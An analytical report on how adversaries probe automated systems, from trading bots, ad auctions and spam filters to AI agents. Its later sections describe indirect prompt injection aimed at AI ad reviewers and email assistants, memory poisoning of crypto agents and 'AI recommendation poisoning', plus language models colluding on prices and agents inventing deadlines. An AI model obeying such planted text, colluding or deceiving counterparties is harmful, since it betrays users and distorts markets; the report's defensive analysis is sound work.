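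The legal question resembles the one in Oslo. The defence argued that the brothers had outwitted predatory traders in a market with no rule against it, while the prosecution called it fraud. The New York jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

### Language models with real money

Language models have also begun to trade, in some tests with real money. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on a public exchange. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and a DeepSeek model finished with a profit. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60% of its stake.

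Observers could follow the models' positions as they traded, so an opponent could in principle have learned their habits. But the losses are not evidence that anyone did, because borrowed money, which magnifies ordinary mistakes, and fees from frequent trading could also explain them. With one account per model and about two weeks of trading, luck may explain much of even the ranking. To show exploitation, an investigator would have to find an opponent whose profits depended on predicting a particular model's response, as the Norwegians' profits did.

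In a clearer attack in March 2025, an intruder took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets. The agent's maintainer said the intruder had gained access to its control panel and queued false instructions there. This was closer to a conventional break-in than to trading against the agent, and the maintainer could respond by securing the panel without changing how the model made decisions.

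Attackers can also target the information a model relies on. In organised red-teaming reported in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan and colleagues planted false entries in the stored memory of cryptocurrency agents built with the ElizaOS software. An agent that later consulted those entries could send funds to the attacker's address while trying to carry out a legitimate request.

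These cases are weaker evidence about rivals than the older trading records. A trading agent that handles thousands of small deals could give opponents the same rapid feedback that Timber Hill's robot did. The agent's replies would probably vary more than the robot's, so an opponent might need more trades to detect a pattern, but there might also be many more patterns to find.

### Knight Capital: a loss without an attacker

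Some of the costliest weaknesses come to light without an opponent. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to a software update that a technician had, by mistake, installed on only seven of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on.

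When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. It made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling only 212 customer orders. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse because those servers began to run the old function too.

The traders on the other side of these deals gained from Knight's mistake without having to probe for it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, which was more in the first ten seconds than the Norwegians made in four months, and more in the first minute than Coscia made in ten weeks. Even a few minutes' delay in fixing the weakness mattered more than how it was discovered.

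Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the old function. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A red team attacking the trading program a week earlier would have found nothing wrong with the eighth server, because the faulty combination of old and new software did not yet exist. A second technician could have found the fault by checking the installation, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure that required such a check.

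## Advertising records: bidding software, fraud and ad review

Knight Capital lost its money through a mistake by its own staff. In search advertising, rival companies' software did what its owners wanted and still exposed a flaw in the design of the market.

When someone searches for "running shoes", the search engine auctions the advertising slots on the results page. Each advertiser states what it will pay for a click, and the highest bidder gets the top slot. Under a *first-price* rule, advertisers pay their own bid each time someone clicks. Many advertisers use software that adjusts their bids to get the highest slot they can afford without paying more than necessary.

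Suppose three shops compete for two slots. A click is worth 80 cents to shop A, 60 cents to shop B and 30 cents to shop C.

1. C bids 30 cents, its limit. B bids 31 cents to get a slot, and A bids 32 cents to get the top one.
2. B's software goes to 33 cents and A's to 34, and they keep outbidding each other by a cent.
3. B reaches 59 cents and A replies with 60. B would now have to pay 61 cents for the top slot, which is more than a click is worth to it.
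4. B's software drops its bid to 31 cents, which is still enough to beat C. A's software sees that 32 cents will keep the top slot and drops too.
5. B bids 33 cents, and the climb starts again.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, found this pattern in real bids. Their records covered 1,000 of the top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003 at Overture, a search advertising company that later became part of Yahoo. The top bids for a keyword rose slowly and then dropped suddenly, forming a sawtooth on a graph. The pattern appeared for most keywords and in most periods. Some of the bidding software apparently belonged to Overture.

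### Who lost money in the bid cycles

When two bidders compete for one slot, the cycles clearly reduce the search engine's revenue. If A and B were the only bidders and the minimum bid was 5 cents, the price would climb from 5 to 60 cents over and over, averaging about 33 cents. If the winner instead paid the loser's bid, and both shops bid what a click was worth to them, A would pay 60 cents for every click.

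Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned under a more elaborate version of that rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence. Revenue would have been about 7% to 9% higher on popular keywords, which averaged at least ten bidders. But across all 1,000 keywords, the typical keyword would have earned about a third less.

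This can happen with the three shops. Suppose the second slot gets 78 clicks for every 100 on the top one, close to the figure Edelman and Ostrovsky used. During the cycles, A and B each pay about 45 cents per click on average, or roughly $81 in total for the 178 clicks. Under the alternative rule, A's presence takes 22 clicks worth 60 cents each from B and 78 clicks worth 30 cents each from C, so A pays $36.60. B's presence only keeps C out of the second slot, so B pays $23.40. The search engine gets $60, about a quarter less than before.

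Edelman and Ostrovsky may have underestimated what the alternative rule would have earned, because they assumed that a click was worth only as much as the advertiser's highest bid that week. They also assumed that advertisers would bid honestly under that rule. Still, the cycles probably cost Overture money on some keywords and cost advertisers money on others. The advertiser who valued the top slot most also lost it about half the time.

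### How long the cycles lasted

Overture held the records of every bid, so it could have seen the problem at any time. One of the clearest examples of the sawtooth pattern in bids dates from 18 July 2002. Edelman and Ostrovsky write that Overture generally used first-price rules throughout the period their data cover, which ended 11 months later.

Other economists date Overture's change of rules to 26 June 2002, before that example. Under the new *second-price* rule, each advertiser paid roughly the bid of the advertiser below it, so the leader no longer saved money by lowering its own bid. In calculating actual revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky also charge each advertiser one cent more than the next bid, which looks more like the new rule than the old one. If the earlier date is right, the bidding cycles continued after Overture changed the rule.

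*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) shows that the second-price rule for search advertising doesn't make honest bidding the best strategy. An advertiser may do better with a cheap second slot than with an expensive first one, so it still has reason to watch its rivals and adjust its bids. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* finds signs of cycles in bidding records from two leading search engines and argues that they can occur under either a first-price or a second-price rule.

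To see whether such behaviour had continued, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. By then, both companies used second-price rules. An advertiser typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, one advertiser regained the top slot within minutes of losing it, while its rival took hours to respond, which suggests a program was bidding against a person or a slower program. Edelman and Ostrovsky could see the rankings but not the bids, so they couldn't rule out technical causes. If these were bid cycles, the problem continued for at least 32 months after the July 2002 example.

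Two competing programs were enough to expose the weakness within hours, faster than most red teams work. But neither advertiser could change the auction's rules, and both could get cheap clicks after each price collapse.

### Software that learns to bid low

Overture's advertisers used software that followed fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) studied bidding programs that learn from experience. It simulated two bidders who both valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each used Q-learning, a simple method in which the program estimates how profitable each bid will be in the long run. The program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates that bid's estimate after seeing the result.

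The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The bidders ended up paying 0.95 on average under second-price rules and 0.24 under first-price rules. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate. They could not send each other messages, and their only record of past auctions was their estimates.

Suppose both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.70 when it does, an average of 0.35 per auction. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. The other program stops winning, searches for a better bid and may also settle on 0.35. Each then earns 0.325 on average, while each program's estimate for 0.30 still reflects the higher profits from before. Both programs are therefore likely to go back to 0.30. Under second-price rules, the winner pays the other side's bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its own, and this pressure toward lower bids disappears.

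In these simulations, the programs also made fewer and fewer random bids, so they soon almost stopped probing each other. But this wasn't the main cause of the low bids. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept a small amount of random bidding going for 100 million auctions, the programs cycled among several low bids and still did not compete fully. Two programs can thus keep testing each other without revealing that both could be beaten. A newcomer bidding 0.50 would win nearly every item from a pair that had settled on 0.24, at least until the pair adjusted. A third learning bidder raised prices in the simulations, but not to the competitive level.

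The seller loses money, and neither bidder has a reason to report it. The seller can fix this by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program that bid 0.30 then learns that this bid would have lost every time to 0.35, so it lowers its estimate of that bid's value and stops returning to it. In the simulations, this restored competitive prices. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it switched its auctions for display advertising (ads on other companies' websites) to first-price rules.

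It's less clear that real advertisers have colluded in this way. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the low prices came from particular versions of Q-learning in which both bidders were alike. Real advertisers value the same slot differently, have limited budgets and use different software. The best field evidence Banchio and Skrzypacz cite comes from petrol stations, whose profit margins rose after they adopted automated pricing.

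Language models may behave similarly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models acting for competing sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and that its findings extend to first-price auctions. Bidders in the auction experiment learned the lowest bid that would have won, so giving bidders this information, which worked as a remedy for Q-learning, may not be enough for language models.

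### Methbot and its invented viewers

The bidding programs competed within the rules, but fraudsters have made money by deceiving the automated systems that buy and sell advertising. They tried to get fake views past the filters that reject them.

Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company that posed as an advertising network. Other networks paid it to place video advertisements on real websites. According to the Department of Justice's 2021 press release *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, the company instead rented more than 2,000 servers and showed the advertisements to its own software. The scheme became known as Methbot.

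Zhukov's team had to fake both the website and the viewer. The servers loaded advertisements on blank pages but reported that the advertisements were on the sites of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. The software simulated mouse movements and scrolling, paused videos halfway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Filters treat traffic from data centres as suspicious, so Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and falsely registered them as belonging to home customers of large internet providers.

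White Ops, which sells protection against advertising fraud, first noticed the activity in September 2015, according to Security Affairs' *MethBot advertising fraud campaign is making up to $5M Revenue per Day*. It saw a sharp increase in October 2016 and published its findings that December. Police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria in 2018. A New York jury convicted him in May 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

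### 3ve and the decision to wait

While assessing the damage from Methbot, Google and White Ops noticed a small network of infected home computers that also viewed advertisements. They later named the operation 3ve, pronounced "Eve". The Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, from November 2018, describes how the software opened hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million computers and loaded advertisements on fake pages. The computers' owners did not know this was happening.

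| | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|
| Start, according to prosecutors | September 2014 | December 2015 |
| Investigators noticed it | September 2015 | By early 2017 |
| End | December 2016 | October 2018 |
| Public exposure | December 2016 | November 2018 |
| Payments for fake views, according to prosecutors | More than $7 million | More than $29 million |

The operators of 3ve adapted to efforts to stop them. Their servers checked whether security companies had flagged a particular infected computer. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) reports that the operators could compare different methods side by side, as a software company does, and that they changed their code after each spike in activity. Scott Spencer, a product manager at Google, told BuzzFeed News, "We would start to filter traffic and we'd see them change things".

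Each filter therefore gave the operators information, much as a spam filter's verdicts helped Lowd and Meek's evader. Google and White Ops contacted the FBI in March 2017 and decided not to block the fraud completely, because that would have alerted the operators. Google let the fake sites earn some money and later refunded its partners. More than 15 companies, some of them competitors, secretly joined the investigation.

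On 22 October 2018, about 19 months after Google and White Ops had gone to the FBI, the FBI and the companies together took over web domains and blocked traffic. The fake requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours. The companies had accepted more losses during the delay in return for a repair that the operators couldn't easily get around, so the delay wasn't the neglect that a long gap between notice and repair usually suggests.

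Part of the remedy was already available in ads.txt, a public file where publishers can list the companies allowed to sell their advertising space. Google and White Ops found that in early 2018, more than 80% of 3ve's offers came from sellers missing from these lists. Buyers who enforced the lists would have rejected those offers automatically, but many weren't yet enforcing them.

Prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes, and five were still at large when the charges became public. Two of the men behind 3ve later pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud* reports that 3ve's leader would forfeit more than $8 million from Swiss bank accounts.

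### Why the estimates of fraud differ so much

The sums proved in court are far smaller than those reported when White Ops exposed Methbot. Krebs on Security (2016) reported White Ops's estimate that Methbot could earn $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. Arbel (2016), in *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam (Update)*, wrote that it might have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at White Ops's low estimate, Methbot would have earned $7 million in less than three days, but prosecutors attributed that amount to it over more than two years.

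White Ops multiplied the number of fake views Methbot could produce by an assumed price of $13 per thousand, without tracing any payments. Buyers may have paid less, and their filters must have rejected many of the views.

The same method would give an absurdly high figure for 3ve, which at its peak made at least three billion offers of advertising space a day. If every offer had led to a sale at $13 per thousand, the operators would have made $39 million a day, more than the total prosecutors counted over nearly three years. Google and White Ops warned that a rise in offers did not necessarily mean a similar rise in charges to advertisers.

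Court figures include only what prosecutors could document, and the $29 million covers just one branch of 3ve, so the true losses could be well above the court figures. There is still little reason to trust a vendor's daily estimate, because a company that sells protection gains customers when the threat looks larger.

Estimates of fraud across the whole industry are no more reliable. Krebs on Security cited $7 billion a year in 2016, and BuzzFeed News cited $19 billion for 2018. Fraud may have grown in those two years, but differences in what people counted as fraud could also explain much of the gap.

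### Instructions for an AI ad reviewer

Advertising platforms also check whether advertisements are scams, and language models now do some of this work. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a web page designed to mislead such a model. Unit 42 had first reported the page in December 2025 and knew of no earlier real-world case of its kind.

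The page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts at indirect prompt injection, most of them invisible to a human visitor. Some were claims that the advertisement had already passed review, and others were instructions to the reviewer to approve it. The page's creators hid the text in many ways and labelled the methods in the code.

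Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in its heading but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a live ad-review system. The page is good evidence that scammers now expect AI reviewers and are willing to attack them, but it doesn't show how well the reviewers resist.

The large number of attempts may mean that the scammers didn't know which would work. If the platform had approved the page, they wouldn't have known which of the 24 attempts was responsible, or whether the reviewer would have approved it anyway. To find out, they could have submitted several versions of the page with one method in each, but a platform that compared advertisements across accounts might notice such a series more easily than a single page with all the methods.

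AI agents could also make fake viewers harder to identify. Methbot's operators worked hard to make their software look like a person. An agent that compares glasses for a real customer is also software that opens pages and may load advertisements, so showing that no human was watching would no longer prove fraud. Advertisers would have to decide whether such visits are worth paying for, and fraudsters would have a reason to disguise their fake viewers as shopping agents.

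## Spam records: filters and evasion over two decades

Spammers have been trying to evade mail filters for far longer than anyone has been trying to evade AI ad reviewers. Spam records reveal little about competing companies, but they cover many years of attacks and repairs, more than any record of AI agents does so far.

Suppose a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the scores of the words in a message, knows only four words. It gives a word one point for each doubling in frequency from legitimate mail to spam and subtracts one for each halving. It blocks any message that scores 3 or more.

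| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 16% | 4% | +2 |
| pills | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| lecture | 1% | 4% | −2 |
| minutes | 2% | 4% | −1 |

A message offering "cheap pills" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "lecture" lowers the score to 3, which is still too high. Adding "minutes" as well lowers it to 2, and the message gets through with the same offer. If enough recipients report such messages, the filter learns that both added words are now as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Their scores rise to zero, and the message scores 5 again. Legitimate mail about lectures is then more likely to be blocked, because the word "lecture" no longer lowers its score.

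SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, adds up points for each message, many of them from rules people write by hand, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". It usually treats a message as spam at 5 points. A spammer's trick can therefore trigger a rule and still get the message through if the rest of the message scores low enough.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that survived

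In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, Pu and Webb (2006) studied what became of such tricks in spam from SpamArchive, a public collection. They used 495 SpamAssassin tests, each for one technique, to track the share of each month's spam that used that technique from 2003 onwards.

*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that the archive supplied an average of 38,889 messages a month. Of the 495 techniques, 236 (48%) fell to zero or nearly zero, which Pu and Webb called extinction. Another 64 (13%) stayed in steady use to the end of the period, which they called co-existence. The other 195 fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

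Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's exercise on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51% of techniques as extinct and 31% as co-existing. The two studies agree closely on extinction, but this may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted the curves, so Irwin and Friedman used their own method, which also counted as extinct techniques that had hardly ever appeared.

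In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages. They compared how common spamming techniques were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Most became rarer, but some spread.

| Technique | Share of spam before detection | Share of spam after detection |
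|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of an Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2% | 9% |

Filters may not have caused the decline of every spam trick. Pu and Webb thought better detection had driven out one popular trick, which used HTML code to disguise words. Calais Guerra and colleagues considered this confirmed because SpamAssassin introduced rules against the trick in 2004. But its use had begun to fall at the end of 2003, so something else, perhaps another filter, must have started the decline.

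The surviving techniques suggest that exposing a weakness did not always lead to a repair. SpamAssassin's developers knew about them and had published rules against them, yet spammers kept using them for years. However, the messages that Calais Guerra and colleagues studied came from spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam, so they show what spammers sent but not what reached anyone's inbox. About 20% of the spam in 2010 was an old-fashioned kind that every version of the filter was fairly good at catching. Its senders may have been using old software or not checking their results.

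A different group of messages, which became the most common kind of spam around 2004, is better evidence of a weakness that went unrepaired. The three oldest versions of SpamAssassin recognised at most 7% of these messages, the 2005 version 22%, and the 2007 version nearly all. A leading filter thus took about three years to deal with them. Users probably fared better than these figures imply, because the researchers had switched off the filter's blacklists of known senders to test only its content rules.

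Filters could also lose earlier repairs. SpamAssassin's developers removed between 122 and 347 old rules in each of the later versions studied. In 2010, spam that the 2007 version would have caught best was becoming more common again, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the missing rules.

### How quickly each side adapted

Microsoft trained an early spam filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, and did not update it for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which to add. By 2007, Microsoft could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour.

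Spammers could easily test a large mail service's filters. They opened accounts there, sent themselves different versions of a message until one got through, and then sent that version in bulk. Some monitored the test accounts and changed the message when it stopped arriving. Several filtering techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail became ineffective within a week of being introduced at Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service.

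Spammers replaced tricks that failed with ones that worked. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numeric codes. Filters could easily detect this, and by 2004 the share was close to zero. Over the same period, the share that broke up words with invisible code, which was harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

But spammers did not always react so fast. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post on a SpamAssassin developer's site, describes a rule that matched 17% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. The rule became public in May 2004 and was included in a release that September, yet it still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. The developer suspected that SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with a provider such as AOL, and that many spammers relied on pirated software they could not update. The first suspicion fits Lowd and Meek's reasoning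 that evaders will send more test messages to a filter that protects more accounts.

The gap between a week and a year makes any single figure for adaptation time misleading. Yearly averages are also hard to interpret. The 2007 version of SpamAssassin was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of that from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that spammers responded to the new rules. However, developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so a new version would fit the previous year's spam best even if spammers ignored it.

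A filter's accuracy can fall even when no one has probed it, because some changes in spam have nothing to do with filters. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes a flood of advertisements in April 2003 for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful signs of spam.

Fawcett argued that researchers were wrong to test filters on fixed collections of mail. The share of spam in these collections ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. One user who kept count found that the daily share varied between 32% and 90% within a month. A filter that does better than another when 80% of mail is spam may do worse when only 40% is. Many collections also lacked reliable dates, so researchers couldn't use them to study change over time.

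A fixed collection of old mail can still help researchers compare learning methods, but it can't help them predict how long a trained filter will keep working. When testers ran older and newer filtering methods on older and newer mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the results. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. Researchers continue to use such collections. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini on SpamAssassin's public collection, which dates from 2006 or earlier. Language models may well have seen those messages in training.

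### Why one sale in 12 million was enough

Spammers' persistence depended on what they earned. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured those earnings in spring 2008 from inside Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. Some of these computers relayed orders from Storm's operators to the rest. The researchers ran eight such relays and changed the links in some of the spam so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One copy, which imitated an online pharmacy, took no payment details, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

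Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send almost 348 million pharmacy messages through these relays. The messages produced 28 sales worth $2,732 in total, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The relays handled about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole campaign probably brought in about $7,000 a day. This estimate is rough because, with only 28 sales, chance could easily have made the measured rate a third too high or too low.

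Commercial spam services charged about $80 per million messages. At that price, sending the 348 million messages would have cost about $28,000, ten times what the messages brought in. If the pharmacy also kept half the revenue, a spammer could break even only by sending them for about $4 per million. Kanich and colleagues therefore think Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam themselves.

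Because the operators owned the network, they could keep trying cheaply. A blocked message cost no more than a delivered one, so they needed no separate budget for probing filters, and any trick that got more mail through raised their income at almost no extra cost. But their margin was narrow, so a defence that forced them to pay ordinary prices for sending would have wiped out their profit, whether or not it caught their latest trick for evading filters.

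### Why filters learned from their failures

By 2007, as much as 80% of email was spam, but only a small fraction of it reached users. Filters improved under attack partly because users could label failures immediately, large providers saw a lot of traffic, and most failures did little harm, though some of these conditions held better than others.

There is good evidence that labelling was fast. Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good. Asking about both kinds helped, because spam complaints reveal only the junk a filter missed, not the legitimate mail it wrongly blocked. Spam traps provided labels without users' help. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's computers against a shared blacklist built from such traps. Most of the Storm computers on the list were there before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of those added later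 appeared within an hour and a half of getting their orders.

Large providers saw an enormous amount of spam, but not necessarily most of it. Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day, enough for it to spot a new trick quickly. But only about 16.5% of the addresses that Storm targeted belonged to the three free mail services that Kanich and colleagues tested. Smaller mail systems depended on shared blacklists and filters, which passed on what other operators had learned only to those that chose to use them. Many of these smaller systems seemed to have no effective protection.

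The harm from a filter's mistake depended on the kind of mail. Fawcett describes an advertisement that gets through as a slight irritation, whereas deleting an important message can do serious harm. Filter owners could therefore let doubtful messages through and learn from the complaints. But Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that infected the computers of people who opened them, so a complaint could help protect later recipients but came too late for anyone already infected. During the experiment, 541 computers ran the researchers' harmless substitute, and the researchers estimated that the real version could have added 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day to the network.

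### Spam written by language models

Language models now write much of the spam that these filters have to classify. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The study estimated that by April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. The researchers used software that detects AI-written text, calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people. They examined only malicious email that Barracuda had caught, so AI's true share of spam was higher if AI-written spam evades filters more often than human-written spam.

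Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes attackers who appear to test different wordings to see which get past defences and attract the most clicks. Spammers did the same with test accounts at Hotmail, but a language model can produce the variations much faster. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Columbia researcher Asaf Cidon did not find this alarming as long as the spam remained text.

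Spam reworded by a language model can get past an old filter. In a laboratory test, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of it, but at most 0.4% of spam disguised by swapping words from a dictionary. Rewording cost $1,700 per million messages. At that price, rewording every message in the 2008 pharmacy campaign would have cost about $590,000, and the campaign earned $2,732. Bulk spammers therefore have a strong reason to reword a few templates and reuse them, which leaves repeated text for filters to match.

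In fraud aimed at particular people, one success can be worth far more than a sale of pills. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. Phishing emails, which are meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money, got almost three times as many clicks when a model tailored them with information from web searches. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation makes large campaigns of this kind up to 50 times as profitable. Opponents can now afford to tailor messages to individuals, which used to be too expensive, and each recipient may get a message that no large provider has seen before.

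Language models can also work as filters. The same paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and never mistook a legitimate message for phishing. This result is promising, but the test was small. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a filter that wrongly flags almost 0.8% of legitimate mail could plausibly have made no such mistakes. At that rate, a busy office might lose important mail every day.

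The owner's instructions can greatly affect how well an AI email agent stops phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that agents failed to stop phishing more than 97% of the time under some instructions. The researchers had searched for instructions that would make the agents fail, so the figure reflects a poor setup rather than a typical one. Spammers could still learn to look for badly configured agents, just as they learned which mail systems had weak filters.

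Assistants that read and answer mail weaken the conditions that helped older filters improve. An attacker can now address instructions to the assistant instead of the person, a technique called indirect prompt injection. If the assistant obeys and the user never opens the message, nobody labels the failure. The harm may also be much greater than a moment's irritation, because an assistant with access to a mailbox can send private information to a stranger. Providers can still compare messages across many accounts, but they need some sign that an assistant did something its user didn't want.

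## Manipulation of AI assistants and agents in live use

Ordinary companies, as well as spammers, now write instructions for AI assistants. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies also used these buttons to ask the assistant to remember them as a trusted source.

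Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. If an assistant stores this one, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and wants advice on what to buy. Microsoft calls the practice *AI recommendation poisoning*.

The trick resembles indirect prompt injection, but the planted text is part of the link, so the assistant receives it as the user's message rather than as part of a web page. Even a model that could reliably tell its user's instructions from outside text might therefore obey the planted text.

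### Thirty-one companies and a free tool

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health, legal services and software. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. A typical prompt instructed the assistant to give a summary and then to trust the company in future conversations. The most extreme prompts put a whole sales pitch, including product features, into the assistant's memory.

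These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone bought anything as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation. But the number of companies is probably too low, because a button that visitors click on a website doesn't have to appear in an email.

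Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a package called CiteMET that supplies ready-made code for the buttons, so the companies didn't have to discover the weakness themselves. The tools' promoters promise to help a website "build presence in AI memory". The 31 companies may therefore represent only a few discoveries, just as participants in the red-teaming competitions reused one template in many scenarios.

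Deliberate research seems to have come first. Microsoft's red team had already listed memory poisoning among the ways agents fail, and Patlan and colleagues had planted false memories in cryptocurrency agents in 2025. The toolmakers added an easy way to reach ordinary users.

Users can read and delete what their assistant remembers, but Microsoft thinks many wouldn't know how to check. An employer's security team can search for links that combine an assistant's address with words such as "remember", although a company using the trick could choose other words. The trick may also help people who had no part in it, because once an assistant treats a site as trusted, it may give extra weight to comments that strangers post there, including malicious ones.

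### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages from the English-speaking web. A program first picked out pages with phrases common in prompt injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Google's model Gemini then classified each text by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

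Most of the early matches were false positives. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote prompt injections to explain them, and a program that only matches phrases can't distinguish a quotation from an attack. The remaining cases varied in purpose.

| Purpose | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Hidden text that asks an assistant to change its tone |
| Guidance | Requests to add useful context to AI summaries |
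| Promotion | Instructions to favour a business, including an elaborate one that marketing software seems to have written |
| Keeping agents away | Requests not to read the site, and a lure to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | A small number of simple attempts, including one author's experiment |
| Destruction | Commands to delete the files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work |

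Google labels only the last two kinds malicious. It repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish the underlying counts. The increase could easily be chance if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. The figure excludes promotion, so it can't show whether more businesses are trying to steer assistants.

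Most of the attempts were crude. Security researchers had published prompts for stealing data through AI systems during 2025, so attackers had up to about a year to copy them. Google found no significant number of attacks that used these prompts and concluded that attackers had not yet applied this research at scale. It also concluded that most of the destructive commands came from individual website authors who were experimenting or playing pranks.

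The researchers already had better methods than the live attackers, who hadn't adopted even the published ones. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that live attackers find weaknesses before researchers do.

### What the scan could have missed

A search that starts with familiar phrases will mostly find attacks that are already known. Suppose 1,000 pages contain crude attacks and 100 contain novel ones, and the phrases appear in 90% of the crude attacks but only 5% of the novel ones. The first stage then finds 900 crude attacks and five novel ones, so novel attacks make up 9% of the total but less than 1% of what the reviewers see. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording. The problem is less serious for the published prompts, because Google knew about them and could have searched for them.

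The archive also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers. Google plans to study social media separately. Web archives also don't include private exchanges, such as messages in which a supplier's agent invents deadlines while negotiating with a retailer's agent, or instructions hidden in an email or a shared document.

The comparison with research is also uneven, because it is between researchers' best work and the typical website. Researchers publish their successful attacks, which real attackers have good reason to hide. At least one live page from the same months, the advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to sway an AI reviewer, was more elaborate than those Google describes.

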